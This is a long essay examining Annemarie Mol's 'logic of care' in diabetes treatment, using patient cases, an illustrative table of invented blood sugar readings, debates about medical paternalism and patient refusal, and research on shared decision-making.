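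Nobody in this story speaks to the employer. A clean cabin with a washbasin would have removed the obstacle for Mr Zomer, and probably pleased the rest of the crew, but a hospital nurse has no say over a building site. Tinkering in the consulting room tends to adjust what the people there can reach, usually the patient, the professionals and their equipment. Mol wants governments to change people's living conditions, but nobody in the clinic she describes has the job of asking for the cabin.

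If the new schedule fails too, Mr Zomer can return and the team will look again. After enough attempts they may give up on tight regulation and settle for a milder regime that he can keep to. Mol does not say whether the single readings worked. She also describes what "the ideal doctor" would say, so the story is partly a model of good care. It still shows that a doctor could easily have thought Mr Zomer had made a decision when the problem was a dirty toilet.

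### Five readings, two ways

The nurse's proposal still gives five readings a week, but the doctor will learn different things from them. Mol prints no readings, so the ones below are invented. They cover one working week of a man who injects insulin, does heavy work and tries to keep his blood sugar below 10 mmol/l.

| | Before breakfast | Before lunch | Mid-afternoon | Before dinner | Bedtime |
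|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9.1 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Tuesday | 8.7 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 11.9 |
| Wednesday | 9.4 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Thursday | 12.8 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Friday | 8.9 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 12.4 |

Six of these 25 values are a problem. Two are below 3.5, the level at which symptoms may start, and four are above 10.

Suppose he takes all five readings on Wednesday. They average 8.2 and none of them is a problem, so the doctor sees a well-regulated patient. If he had picked Tuesday, the average would have been almost the same, 8.1, but the doctor would have seen hypoglycaemia in the afternoon and a high level at bedtime. She could have guessed that he ate a lot to recover from the hypoglycaemia and that this caused the high level. Five readings on one day can reveal a chain of events like that, but they don't show what happened on the other four days.

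Suppose he takes one reading each morning before breakfast. This is the easiest schedule for him, because he never has to measure at work. The doctor sees five morning readings that average 9.8 and can tell that Thursday was out of line with the rest, but she sees neither episode of hypoglycaemia. She might even conclude that his levels are a little high and raise the dose, which could push his afternoon levels even lower.

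He could also take his one reading at a different time each day, from before breakfast on Monday to bedtime on Friday. He would write down 9.1, 6.8, 6.3, 8.2 and 12.4. In the notebook, these five days look like a single day on which his blood sugar fell and then rose sharply. The doctor cannot tell whether 12.4 is normal for him at bedtime or was particular to that Friday. If the man shifted the times by one each week, he would cover every combination of weekday and time in five weeks. He would also have to measure at work on two days each week.

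None of the three schedules is best in theory. Mr Zomer might actually take the daily reading at home, and a few readings are more useful than a full schedule he doesn't follow. But the daily reading misses the hours when he does heavy work, and tight regulation makes a hypoglycaemia more likely. With only morning readings, the team would have to be careful about lowering his levels any further. By making the measuring easier, the nurse may have made the original goal unachievable, at least until somebody finds a way for him to measure in the afternoon.

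### Thresholds and target values

In the logic of choice, the facts have to be established before the patient weighs them. Even the lower limit of normal blood sugar is hard to establish in advance, since the textbook puts it at 3.5 mmol/l and the thesis from hospital Z at 3.9, each for a good reason. Both writers were careful to qualify their figures. The textbook offers its figure as the criterion "in general", and the thesis says that one may define hypoglycaemia this way.

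The difference matters to a patient when her monitor reads 3.7, which is hypoglycaemia by the thesis's definition but not by the textbook's. She can ignore it if she is about to sit down to dinner, but she should eat first if she is going to dig the garden for an hour. If she has had diabetes so long that she no longer feels the early signs of low blood sugar, she should act at a higher reading than someone who still feels them. Mol lists considerations like these, along with the effort of measuring, and concludes that a good cut-off point depends on the person and the situation.

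The lower figure relates to what patients can feel, and the higher one to something only a laboratory can detect. Mol and Law (2004), in *Embodied Action, Enacted Bodies*, start from the familiar idea that a living body is both an object, which doctors measure, and a subject, the person whose body it is. A reading of 3.7 belongs to the body as object, and dizziness to the body as subject. In *The Logic of Care*, Mol argues that the clinic is most concerned with a third thing, the body that people "do", meaning what they do with it and to it. A patient deciding whether to eat before gardening considers the number, how she feels and her plans, without having to settle which of them describes her real condition.

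This flexibility has limits. A blood sugar level of 15 is too high for anybody with diabetes, and at 2 a person has to eat at once, because if she stops to consider her options she will soon be unable to act on them. Hospital staff call such results "blood values", and Mol finds the word apt because nobody in a clinic can read a 15 without seeing that something is wrong. She calls such numbers fact-values, since they are both facts and judgements.

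People without diabetes rarely go above 8 mmol/l, but that fact is of little use to someone who has to regulate her blood sugar by hand. She needs a target value for the upper limit. Epidemiological research suggested 10, which was sensible for many patients. Mol describes others for whom it was too ambitious, such as people who had only just learned they had diabetes, people going through a bad period, and people who felt like failures whenever the monitor read 11. In her view, a good target value is one that a person can reach with the available technology without spoiling daily life too much.

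The doctor cannot tell at the outset whether a blood sugar target of 10 is right for Mr Zomer, because she doesn't yet know whether he can measure at work, and neither of them will find out until he has tried. So they set the target as part of the treatment, and may change it later. Mol asks whether measuring one's own blood sugar is a condition for tight regulation or a consequence of it. She thinks the question has no good answer, because patients have to measure to regulate tightly, and they measure so often because they are regulating tightly.

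Trials can establish that people who keep their blood sugar levels low have fewer complications, but not whether that is worth the trouble to a particular person. They also can't establish whether she would live better by sticking to fixed routines or by adjusting her insulin to what happens each day, though both may keep her levels equally stable.

A defender of choice might answer that tinkering is only a series of choices, in which the patient repeats the sequence of facts, choice and action in shorter cycles. This is largely true of Mr Zomer, who agreed at each step. But he had already made up his mind when he first got into trouble, and asking him to decide again would not have helped. He was helped by a proposal that did not exist until he had described the building site to the nurse. A clinic committed to choice could also work out new options in this way without breaking its principles.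 But the two logics direct attention to different things, and a doctor who believes her task ends with a clear explanation is less likely to ask about practical details such as access to toilets.

If the target moves whenever the patient misses it, the team may never notice that the treatment is failing. Mol refers to her colleague Rita Struhkamp, who found that therapists at a rehabilitation centre needed goals to give their work direction. The goals shifted as bodies improved more or less than expected and patients changed their priorities. Struhkamp saw nothing wrong with that, but she thought it was a mistake to use the same goals to evaluate the treatment, and asked for evaluations that allow for changing goals. In diabetes care, a laboratory can measure HbA1c and a specialist can examine the eyes, whatever target the team sets. These checks show whether the patient is getting worse,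 but not whether a stricter regime would have been bearable.

### Devices that change their own purpose

Doctors introduced home blood sugar monitors to help patients reach a goal, but using them led doctors to set a stricter one. When patients still went to the laboratory every few months, everyone was pleased if a patient's blood sugar before breakfast was below 10. Patients with a monitor could measure all day, so doctors began to ask many of them to stay below 10 all day, which was much harder. This differs from the simple view of technology, in which people decide what they want and then look for a tool that will achieve it.

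As Mol says, the stricter regime required more than the monitor. It also needed fast-acting insulin, research on complications, doctors who trusted patients to look after themselves, and patients with the time and will to do so. Arguably, people revised their aims because a better result had come within reach, as people ordinarily do. Mol's language of "unruly" technologies makes this sound stranger than it is. Still, a patient who had been doing well by the old standard could now be doing badly without any change in her body, and she had much more work to do.

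Patients first used blood sugar monitors to guard against high levels. Stricter regulation then made hypoglycaemia more common, so they began using the monitors to check for low levels too. They need to measure because people can feel bad after a steep drop in blood sugar, even when it isn't low. Someone who has gone from 15 to 8 should not eat, while someone who feels much the same at 4 should have an apple or a sandwich.

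Mol's other example is diet. For decades, doctors told people with diabetes to avoid sugar. This was unpleasant and set them apart at parties, where the host might buy them a special sugar-free treat. When fast-acting insulin arrived, doctors changed the advice, and people were glad that they could eat cake as long as they balanced it with insulin and exercise. But one patient found that other guests now pressed cake on him because he had eaten some last time, and balancing carbohydrates was much harder to explain than "I'm not allowed sugar." Nobody had noticed that the old rule protected people from others' meddling until the rule was gone.

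A clinical trial would probably have missed this, because researchers decide at the start which outcomes to measure and can't list effects that nobody expects. Mol therefore wants doctors and nurses to treat each new prescription as a small experiment and to ask patients about whatever has happened since. A doctor who hears about the cake can't bring back the old rule, but she and the patient can work out a short sentence for him to use at birthdays.

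The largest change of this kind came with insulin itself. Before factories produced it, dying young of type 1 diabetes was a tragic fate. Now an adult who has insulin and refuses to inject it is, in effect, committing suicide, an act for which others may hold them to account. Mol speculates that if industrial production had proved impossible, researchers would have worked harder on protecting or repairing the pancreas. Many people would have died early in the meantime, but the eventual treatment might have been better. No one can check this, but it is a useful reminder that insulin treats diabetes without curing it.

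Much of this adjustment concerns equipment, which may surprise readers who associate care with warmth. The University of Amsterdam describes *Care in Practice*, a collection Mol later edited with Ingunn Moser and Jeannette Pols, as an inquiry into how care is a matter of tinkering. The contributors give a prominent place to the material world, which people usually think of as cold.

### Dirk Gevaert and two kinds of balance

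Sometimes no adjustment solves the problem. Dirk Gevaert is 32 and runs a small company. He drives to see his clients and wants to avoid hypoglycaemia at the wheel, because he might cause an accident or lose his licence. So he eats plenty and uses insulin sparingly, which keeps his blood sugar fairly high. That makes him safer on the road but puts his eyes and arteries at risk. If he lowered his blood sugar target, he might have to give up work that he is proud of and that supports him and his employees.

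According to Mol, clinicians usually respond to such a conflict by looking for a compromise. She doesn't describe any attempts in this case, but he could, for example, measure before each journey, talk to some clients by phone, or hire a driver. Each of these might let him lower his levels a little. If no compromise works, Mol says, he has to choose between his company and his health. He may go home and talk it over with the people close to him. She adds that he would not have much of a choice in a country where he had no other way to earn a living.

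Gevaert's case also affects other road users. Many countries require doctors to state whether a patient with diabetes is fit to drive. Mol reports that many doctors dislike this duty because it turns them from helpers into inspectors. It also conflicts with patient choice, though a liberal can justify it by the danger to others on the road. Gevaert's caution happens to protect them. If he tightened his regulation and kept driving, he would improve his long-term health but put them at greater risk, and care focused on him as a patient, however attentive, would not take their interests into account.

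Gevaert's dilemma shows that the logic of care has a place for choice. Mol thinks that the question in a clinic is more often what a person can manage to do than which good to prefer. She gives no figures, and how often each question comes up probably varies a lot between diseases. Gevaert's dilemma also looks different after some tinkering, because a man who has tried measuring before each trip knows more about what he would be giving up than one who has only thought about it.

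Mol objects that such a decision can't be made like an accountant's balance, by adding up advantages and disadvantages, because the entries don't stay the same. Gevaert's risk at the wheel depends on how often he measures his blood sugar, and the threat to his company depends on whether he could run it from a desk. She compares balancing to what a dancer or high-wire artist does, staying upright by continually shifting weight. Everything in a patient's life, including the dose, the job, the mealtimes and the patient's hopes, can change, but only within limits, and Mol calls such things "viscous". Even after a patient gets them all to fit, her fingers may start to lose their sensitivity, her parents may need looking after, or she may have to fly across several time zones.

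For a decision as large as giving up a company, it would be a good idea to redo the balance sheet of Gevaert's options each month with better estimates. Mol's picture works better for everyday decisions. A person with diabetes who has to eat when their blood sugar is 3 mmol/l may wonder what to do at 6 with an hour of climbing ahead, and they are unlikely to stop on a mountain path to list the pros and cons.

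People with diabetes also don't want to think about it all day. Working out each meal afresh is exhausting, so most people experiment until they have a routine that works, such as two sandwiches for lunch on weekdays and three on a Saturday before football. They keep to that routine until something changes, so a patient who has stopped tinkering may already have one that works.

### Mrs Jansen's fingertip and letting go

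The diabetes nurse teaches Mrs Jansen to measure her blood sugar because doing so may save her sight. The nurse also tells her to prick the side of her finger, since she will need the top for touch if she goes blind anyway. Mol sees the attitude of the whole clinic in this advice, which helps Mrs Jansen prevent blindness while preparing her for it. The nurse can encourage her and be honest with her at the same time, and Mrs Jansen loses nothing by pricking the side if she keeps her sight.

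Good doctors don't promise too much. One physician told her interviewer that it is hard to ask people to watch themselves all the time when they may feel perfectly well. Her patients then see somebody in the waiting room who has lost a leg, and ask whether they will escape this if they try really hard. She can't tell them that they will, because a patient may do everything well and still lose a leg. A patient who had been promised otherwise would then feel cheated, or think she must have done something wrong.

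How hard a doctor pushes depends on the patient. One woman looked after her family, her work and her ideals but neglected her blood sugar, and her doctor asked her severely whether she really wanted to die early or go blind. Doctors take the opposite approach with people who are alarmed by a single reading of 11. One called them "the worst people" and told them such readings were to be expected. Both remarks are meant to encourage moderation, and a patient who heard the wrong one might harm herself.

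Letting go can mean not worrying about one bad reading, abandoning a target, or accepting that a patient will not do more than he does. At the end of life it means offering company and comfort instead of another treatment. Mol gives no rule for when to let go, and says only that the limit is uncertain. This is honest, but a tired doctor who gives up on a difficult patient can describe what she is doing in the same words. The doctor and the nurse in hospital Z who had stopped urging one man to look after himself kept seeing him and answering his questions, which is probably the best evidence available that they had not abandoned him.

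### Shared doctoring

Mr Zomer's doctor proposed the stricter regime, his nurse changed the schedule and he did the measuring, or tried to. Mol calls this shared doctoring, tinkering done jointly by patient, professionals, relatives and devices. Tasks move between them. In hospital a nurse injects a new patient's insulin, and soon the patient learns to do it herself. "I cannot follow you around all day long," the nurse explains to Mrs Jansen, who will want to go home at some point. For Mrs Sanders, whose husband has dementia and sometimes hits her, a visit to the diabetes clinic is also a break, because a home-care nurse looks after him while she is away. She would rather not put him in a nursing home, but because of him she loses sleep and misses the exercise class her doctor recommended, so a doctor who wanted to improve her blood sugar would have to take the marriage into account.

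Anyone who does this work must be knowledgeable, accurate and skilful, as professionals must be under the logic of choice. Mol adds that they must also be attentive, inventive, persistent and forgiving. Mr Zomer needed a nurse attentive enough to ask about his work and inventive enough to see that five readings could be spread over five days. Persistence and forgiveness are harder to combine, because a nurse who is only persistent will nag, and one who is only forgiving will tell him that the notebook doesn't matter. He needed her to excuse the empty pages and still care whether he filled the next ones.

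Mol also offers shared doctoring as a way of making expertise more democratic. People usually try to do this by putting someone above the experts, either a government that regulates them or a patient who tells them what to do. Mol wants everyone to take part in the work and treat each other's experience as knowledge. Mr Zomer, for example, knew something that no specialist could have known. She cares more about whether everyone's activities fit together than about who is in charge. That is reasonable as long as people agree. When they don't, one person's view has to prevail, and the doctor writes the prescriptions while the patient decides what happens at home.

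Much of what people learn in this way never reaches other clinics. A nurse who has heard about the toilet on the building site may think of it when the next road worker comes in, but a nurse in another town won't. Pichelstorfer's doubt about how a way of caring spreads from one setting to another applies here. Mol proposes reviving the case history, the old medical genre in which a doctor describes one remarkable patient to colleagues. She would let nurses and patients write them too. The histories would cover things like insurance arrangements and the local swimming pool, and report failures as well as successes. She complains that professionals now have to fill in evaluation forms that encourage self-praise. Case histories would help other clinics ask better questions, but finding out how many patients do better with one reading a day would require counting them.

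The work is also exhausting. Professionals train for years to respond to suffering while accepting that their efforts may fail. Patients have to do both at once with their own suffering, usually without any training, and Mol thinks their task is by far the harder one. She asks where they can find the courage and energy, and has no general answer except that nobody should have to do it alone. She points out that even doctors need professional care when they fall ill.

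## Is the logic of care paternalism?

Shared doctoring goes well when patients and professionals want roughly the same thing. Patients won the legal right to decide partly because doctors had long taken this agreement for granted. In 1961 the American psychiatrist Donald Oken asked doctors at a Chicago hospital what they told people with cancer, and about 90 per cent preferred not to reveal the diagnosis. They thought they were protecting their patients' hope. When other researchers repeated the questionnaire in the late 1970s, 97 per cent of doctors preferred to tell patients.

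American surgeons of that period often took a sample of a suspicious breast lump while the woman was under anaesthetic and, if they found cancer, removed the breast in the same operation. They believed she needed this, though it meant she went to sleep without knowing whether she would lose the breast. In 1985 a team led by the surgeon Bernard Fisher reported that women with small tumours who kept the breast and had radiotherapy survived at similar rates to women whose breast was removed.

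People who remember this history have reason to be wary of the logic of care, because it starts from what patients need rather than what they want. In a clinic, a professional usually decides what a patient needs, and may sincerely mistake their own view of what is best for the patient's need. Cordey, Chatelard and colleagues (2024), in *Ordinary defensive medicine*, held group discussions with 38 general practitioners, most of them French or Swiss, about whether medicine was taking over too much of life. Only one group also discussed too little medicine. Its members talked about patients who did not follow their advice, and some counted this as a shortage of medicine. A doctor who thinks this way would see an unmet need in a patient who has considered a test and declined it.

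Mol knows that care and mastery went together in the old medicine. She credits the social scientists who attacked medical power in the 1960s and 1970s with shaking the arrogance of many doctors, but complains that they criticised without saying what good care would be. She thinks this left the subject to people interested in efficiency, and the ideal of choice filled the gap. To defend care against the charge of paternalism, she has to show that good clinicians today act differently from Oken's doctors.

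### The question about going blind

One of Mol's own examples is mildly paternalistic. A doctor asks a woman who has neglected her blood sugar whether she really wants to go blind, steering her decision for her own good. His question has only one acceptable answer, and he plays on her fear to get it. He also seems to assume that her eyes should matter more to her than her job or her ideals.

Mol calls his manner somewhat rough but defends what he does. She says that supporting patients is different from going along with what they want, and that a good professional offers a counterweight to their wishes. She describes people's minds as "full of gaps, contradictions and obsessions", so a doctor who only repeats a patient's thoughts back to her is not much help. Doctors also reassure people who panic over one high reading. This is good evidence against the suspicion that clinicians only want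 obedience, because a doctor who wanted obedience would welcome patients who measure too much.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished hard paternalism from soft paternalism. Hard paternalists override a competent person's informed decision. Soft paternalists interfere only when someone has not really decided, because they are ignorant, confused or under pressure, or to find out whether they have. The doctor in Mol's example may only be finding out. That depends on how he treats the woman's answer, which Mol does not report. If she said that her mother is dying, that she knows the risk, and that she will not measure four times a day this year, he could ask what she could manage, which would be good doctoring. If he instead repeated his question more loudly at each visit, he would be trying to frighten her into giving up a decision she had already made.

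Doctors feel most entitled to interfere when a patient's decision contradicts the patient's own values. The surgeon Atul Gawande describes a patient, Lazaroff, who was dying of cancer and insisted on a dangerous spinal operation. Lazaroff had been afraid of dying on machines in intensive care, as his wife had, and he died that way after the operation. Gawande concluded that Lazaroff had chosen badly and that doctors may sometimes intervene in such choices. In *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska warns against taking this too far, arguing that it is hard to judge from outside whether someone is exercising autonomy, and that a person who chooses against their own values may still be exercising it.

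The woman who neglects her blood sugar presumably also values her eyesight, so her doctor might conclude that she isn't really choosing and that he may choose for her. Assuming that something practical got in the way, as Mol does about Mr Zomer's empty notebook, is less dangerous because it leaves the decision with the patient. But a clinician who always assumes this may never notice when a patient is refusing.

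### Who is in charge, and what to do

Mol's most general reply is that the objection exaggerates what doctors can do. They cannot make anyone inject insulin at home or stop anyone from injecting a lethal dose. A patient such as Mrs Alzari, who has just learned to inject, follows the prescription because she would rather live. Her most urgent question at the clinic is therefore what to do, rather than who is in charge.

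This is a convincing description of many consultations about insulin, but it answers the charge of paternalism only as far as force is concerned, and people can steer each other without force. Oken's doctors did not compel anyone, but they kept quiet, and their patients planned their remaining months without knowing that they were dying. A diabetes doctor also decides which regimes to mention and how alarming to make the complications sound. Nobody can force Mrs Alzari to inject, but she depends on her doctor to tell her the alternatives.

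Mol also replies that good clinicians don't moralise. When a patient seems to have stopped caring, a good doctor becomes serious and asks what is troubling them instead of scolding them. Mol's reason is that scolding doesn't work. If a study showed that shame lowered HbA1c, a clinician with only this reason would have to start shaming people, whereas one who believed in patients' rights would have another reason to refuse. Mol would probably refuse too, because shame spoils the life that treatment is meant to improve, but she would have to weigh that harm against the benefit.

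### Moral acts and active patients

In her last chapter, Mol argues that the two logics conflict because they rest on different ideas of what a moral act is. Under the logic of choice, autonomy and equality are good and oppression is bad. Beyond that, its defenders try to avoid judging, because they think each person should decide which treatment or which life is best. People may decide for themselves how to value almost anything except autonomy. The typical moral act is therefore a judgement. Customers judge privately and need only say "I want this", while citizens judge in public, arguing for and against until they reach a verdict.

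Under the logic of care, attentiveness is good and neglect is bad, and the typical moral act is practical work. Mol's examples include a nurse gently folding a patient's skin before an injection, patients telling each other what happened to them, and the first person to receive insulin, who took a risk that benefited later patients. He was Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old boy in Toronto who was close to death in 1922. His father gave the doctors permission, so even this example involved consent, though not the patient's.

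Mol also contrasts consultation with debate, in which participants use arguments against each other and the better argument should win. In a good consultation, people exchange experiences, suggestions and words of comfort. Mol says conflicting stories tend to enrich each other, unlike conflicting arguments, which weaken each other. Exchanging stories is a good way to find out why a treatment isn't working. It is less useful when a surgeon has to know soon whether to operate, because then somebody has to decide.

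Mol has a similar objection to questionnaires that have patients rate their quality of life from, say, 1 to 5. To answer, patients have to look at their lives from outside, as spectators. When a patient tells her doctor that her quality of life is low, the doctor will ask "What exactly is going wrong?" or "How can I help you?", questions that don't treat her as passive. Mol thinks this is the right response, because the patient is in the middle of living her life.

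Mol stretches the word "active" very far, however. A patient who can't inject her own insulin is active because she lets the nurse do it "instead of fighting". A patient on artificial feeding is still active because her cells burn sugar. Mol wants to avoid dividing people into the able and the unable, which is generous to people who are very ill. But if everyone who is alive is active, a clinic could call all its patients active, even those nobody had ever asked for an opinion. And if letting the nurse inject counts as taking part, fighting her off should count too, since resisting treatment is at least as active as allowing it.

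### Refusal and decisions that cannot be undone

Mol accepts that competent adults may refuse treatment, but she describes no patient who does so after careful thought. She says, reasonably, that patients rarely refuse insulin altogether, but the right to refuse protects exactly the few people whose decision everyone else finds incomprehensible.

An English court heard such a case in 1994. C was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, and he had gangrene in one foot. A surgeon gave him about a 15 per cent chance of survival unless he had his leg amputated below the knee. C said he would rather die with two feet than live with one. He accepted less drastic treatment, and the immediate danger passed. The hospital would not promise never to amputate, so he went to court. The judge found that he understood his situation despite his delusions,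 and forbade the operation without his written consent.

After C's refusal, the doctors did much as the logic of care would recommend. They tried something else, watched what happened, and the foot improved. But they did this because C had ruled out the treatment they preferred, so a patient's refusal can lead a clinic to start tinkering. Without the right to refuse, C would probably have lost the foot, and nobody would have learned that the other treatment could work.

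An amputation also shows why trying, adjusting and trying again can't always replace a decision. Mr Zomer could go back to his old schedule if the new one failed, but an amputation can't be reversed. A woman deciding about amniocentesis faces a risk that no later adjustment will undo, so it matters whether she decided or somebody decided for her. Mol admits that some choices in cancer care can't be tinkered with. *Choice and / or Care?* (Ozhiganova, Kurlenkova and colleagues, 2018) reports a round table on her book that included a member of the community of patients with diabetes. The participants asked how far her distinction would apply to AIDS, paediatrics or obstetrics, where people make decisions in other ways. In obstetrics, for example, one hurried decision may affect two people for life.

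Another problem is that Mol offers no way to end a dispute when both sides have listened and neither has changed its mind, although she expects care to involve conflict and misunderstanding. Under a patient law, the patient's refusal settles the dispute. That can be a poor way to end a conversation, but it prevents the more powerful person from winning simply by persisting.

Power is the subject Mol most deliberately sets aside. In her notes she praises an article by Barbara Ellen Smith about black lung disease, which coal miners get from dust. Smith showed that doctors who sided with the miners defined the disease differently from doctors who sided with the mining companies. Mol says that she studies tensions between logics, not between classes of people. She also mentions sociologists who described how patients became members of the care team and who thought this silenced resistance to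 medicine. She recommends their books as an antidote to the belief that patients simply gain freedom, but thinks the writers still rely on the old opposition between freedom and submission. That opposition may well be too crude for hospital Z, but it is still needed to understand the position of a miner whose doctor works for the mine.

Some patients distrust clinics for good reason. From 1932 to 1972 the United States Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in about 400 Black men in Alabama. Its doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. For most of that time a nurse, Eunice Rivers, visited the men, drove them to examinations and got to know their families. Mol would not call this good care, because the doctors were not trying to improve the men's lives. But the men could not see the doctors'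 purpose behind the nurse's kindness and persistence. To protect themselves, they needed the facts and a real chance to say no.

### Independent living and relational autonomy

Many people with long-term illnesses and disabilities have asked for more control over their care. In 1983 a group of people with AIDS met in Denver and wrote what are now known as the Denver Principles. They claimed the right to full explanations of medical procedures, to choose or refuse treatments, and to refuse to take part in research without losing their care. They also asked to be involved in decisions at every level and to serve on the boards of the organisations that provided services. They wanted both the right to choose and a part in running the services, and the second is close to what Mol means by sharing the work.

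Disabled activists went further. Ed Roberts, who used a wheelchair and a ventilator after having polio, helped found a centre for independent living in Berkeley, California, in 1972. The movement that grew out of it redefined independence, so that a woman who needs an hour's help to get dressed is independent if she decides who helps her, when and how. Activists in Britain later campaigned for public money for disabled people to employ their own assistants. Many of them disliked the word "care", which they associated with institutions and with other people making decisions for them.

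This challenge is harder for Mol to answer than the liberal theories she criticises. The activists agreed with her that everyone depends on other people, but they asked who gives the instructions. Most of them also accepted part of her case against neglect, because an assistant who doesn't turn up leaves a person in bed all day. Mol says she shares with disability studies an interest in how bodies live in their surroundings, though she writes little about housing, transport or work. If she had followed her patients into those settings, she would have met more situations where their concern was who was in charge. People with diabetes may also want firm advice from a doctor in the clinic and no interference at home.

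Philosophers who write about relational autonomy try to keep the ideal of autonomy without treating people as solitary individuals. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several versions of the idea in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). In the more modest versions, people need relationships to become autonomous. Children learn to judge for themselves because adults take their judgements seriously, and a patient whose doctors constantly interrupt her may stop trusting what she notices about her own body. In the stronger versions, autonomy partly consists in the relationships themselves, so a person dominated by someone else isn't autonomous, however calmly she makes up her mind. *The fertility of moral ambiguity in precision medicine* (Knox and Svendsen, 2023) reports that the political scientist Barbara Prainsack takes up the idea because relatives, friends and clinicians largely shape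 patients' decisions.

Much of what Mol admires would count as support for autonomy in this sense. The nurse who teaches Mrs Alzari to inject gives her a skill that lets her leave the hospital, and one of the psychiatrists in Mol's prologue thought that patients often had to learn to make choices. Mol avoids the word "autonomy". In a note she cites her colleague Dick Willems, who found that patients caring for themselves with medical devices gain agency, the capacity to act, rather than autonomy.

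Someone who uses "agency" can ask whether a patient is now able to do more, while someone who uses "relational autonomy" can also ask whether she is better able to question the people who help her. The second person would notice if a patient had learned to inject insulin perfectly but no longer dared to disagree with her nurse. The danger of relational autonomy is that a doctor might decide a patient is too oppressed by her family to be autonomous, and overrule her for that reason. Jaworska's warning about judging such things from outside applies here too.

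### Shared decision-making

In shared decision-making, clinician and patient reach a treatment decision together. Glyn Elwyn, a researcher in general practice, and his colleagues described its best-known form in 2012 and revised it in 2017. The consultation has three stages. In "team talk" the clinician explains that there is a decision to make, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. In "option talk" the two compare the alternatives and their risks. In "decision talk" they work towards a decision that fits the patient's informed preferences. Many clinicians also use a decision aid, such as a leaflet, video, website or set of cards, that lays out the options and helps patients think about what matters to them.

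Dawn Stacey and colleagues' 2024 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, covered 209 randomised trials of decision aids, with more than 107,000 people facing 71 different decisions. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than people who had usual care. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. There is much less evidence on health. The previous edition of the review, from 2017, reported no harm to people's health, but neither edition showed that decision aids make people healthier.

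That isn't necessarily a failure, since many of these aids are for decisions in which neither option is clearly better for health. But the main measures in these trials (knowledge, understanding of risk, and whether the decision matches the patient's values) all concern how well people choose, and were not designed to show how patients got on with the treatment at home. Mol's complaint that researchers fix their measures in advance would also apply to these trials. The three stages also assume that the options exist before the conversation starts. Mr Zomer and his doctor could have followed all three stages perfectly, and he would still have come back with an empty notebook. In this standard form, shared decision-making extends the logic of choice, with the clinician as a companion to the patient who chooses.

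Victor Montori, a diabetes specialist at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, has tried to change this. In 2006 he and the health researchers Amiram Gafni and Cathy Charles argued that the usual model did not suit chronic disease, because people with diabetes carry out most of their treatment themselves and can often reverse a decision with little loss. They therefore added a continuing partnership between patient and clinician, and made acting on the decision part of the process. *Shared decision-making as a method of care* (2023), which Montori wrote with other colleagues, goes further and treats the conversation as part of caring for the patient, like taking a history or examining the body. Some problems call for comparing options, while others require patient and clinician to settle a conflict, solve a practical difficulty or work out what the illness means for the patient's life.

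This is very close to shared doctoring, and the nurse who asked about the building site could have described her work this way. It still requires the patient and the clinician to arrive at a plan that makes sense to both of them, a requirement that Mol leaves vague. It joins the two logics better than the three-stage version does. It is less clear whether it also makes patients healthier. In a trial published in 2009, Montori's group gave 48 patients with type 2 diabetes cards comparing diabetes drugs, while 37 others had usual care. The patients with cards were more involved in the decision, but their HbA1c was no better six months later. The trial was small, and it tested an aid for choosing a drug, not the broader method that Montori described later.

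Professionals still seem torn between care and choice. This dilemma was one of two that kept coming up in four workshops that Knox and Svendsen ran in Copenhagen in 2019 and 2020 with doctors, statisticians, policymakers and others who work on precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes and other personal data. Instead of contrasting the two, as Mol does, participants in the Russian round table suggested that choice might be an important part of care. This fits the cases above better than a strict opposition does, because C's refusal led to a treatment that worked, and the people who met in Denver wanted both to choose and to be looked after.

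Surveys suggest that many patients see it this way too. In a 2002 national survey of about 2,750 American adults, analysed by Wendy Levinson and colleagues, 96 per cent wanted their doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52 per cent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Betty Chewning and colleagues, who reviewed 115 studies in 2012, found that most patients preferred to share decisions in 71 per cent of the studies from 2000 onwards, compared with half of the earlier ones. The wish to take part seems to have grown, though the studies asked different people different questions. Levinson's figures also show that many patients want to be asked their opinion but don't want to make the final decision, so a clinic that only asked patients whether they wanted to decide could easily neglect the half who said no.

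Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was one patient who wanted someone else to decide. He was an expert on the oesophagus and developed cancer there. Colleagues sent him so much conflicting advice that he and his family, several of whom were also doctors, became increasingly distressed. Then a friend told him he needed a doctor who would take responsibility for his care in a paternalistic manner. He took the advice and felt immense relief. *Two cheers for medical paternalism*, a post on the blog The Incidental Economist, tells his story and concludes that patients both want and benefit from a kind of medical paternalism. The post accepts informed consent but argues that a patient goes to a physician "for expert care, not a medical education".

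Ingelfinger's case is weaker support for paternalism than it looks, because nobody overrode him. He knew more about his disease than almost any other patient, asked a doctor to take over, and could have dismissed that doctor the next day. Oken's patients had not asked a doctor to decide for them, since they did not know there was anything to decide.

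## What have later studies of care found?

Researchers in Scandinavia and the Netherlands have taken up Mol's invitation to try the logic of care outside hospital Z. Their studies are small and rely almost entirely on interviews and observation, and none measured whether patients became healthier. They are most useful for showing how adjustment works, or fails, under other rules and budgets.

### A clinic that bent its own rules

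*Adjusting health care* (á Rogvi, Guassora and colleagues, 2021) is the later study closest to Mol's own fieldwork. It describes a hospital clinic in a deprived part of the Danish capital region, based on 11 days of observation, 29 transcribed consultations, and interviews with 16 people with type 2 diabetes and 12 professionals. Nurses there saw patients who turned up without an appointment. The nurses could book an hour instead of half an hour without asking anyone, and some staff came in early for people whose jobs kept them away after eight.

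A man the researchers call Nadim dropped in on his way home from an X-ray. He was a patient at another hospital, could not read, and was having trouble with his insulin. When a nurse showed him how to set the pen to 12 units, he couldn't see the numbers, and he confused 12 with 21, a dose that could have caused serious hypoglycaemia. The nurses decided he could learn to inject with an insulin that was simpler to handle and needed only one injection a day. One of them phoned the other hospital, got past a secretary and an automated menu, and had to press a colleague there to help Nadim. She told him to ask for a home-care nurse and wrote the department's number on a sticky note.

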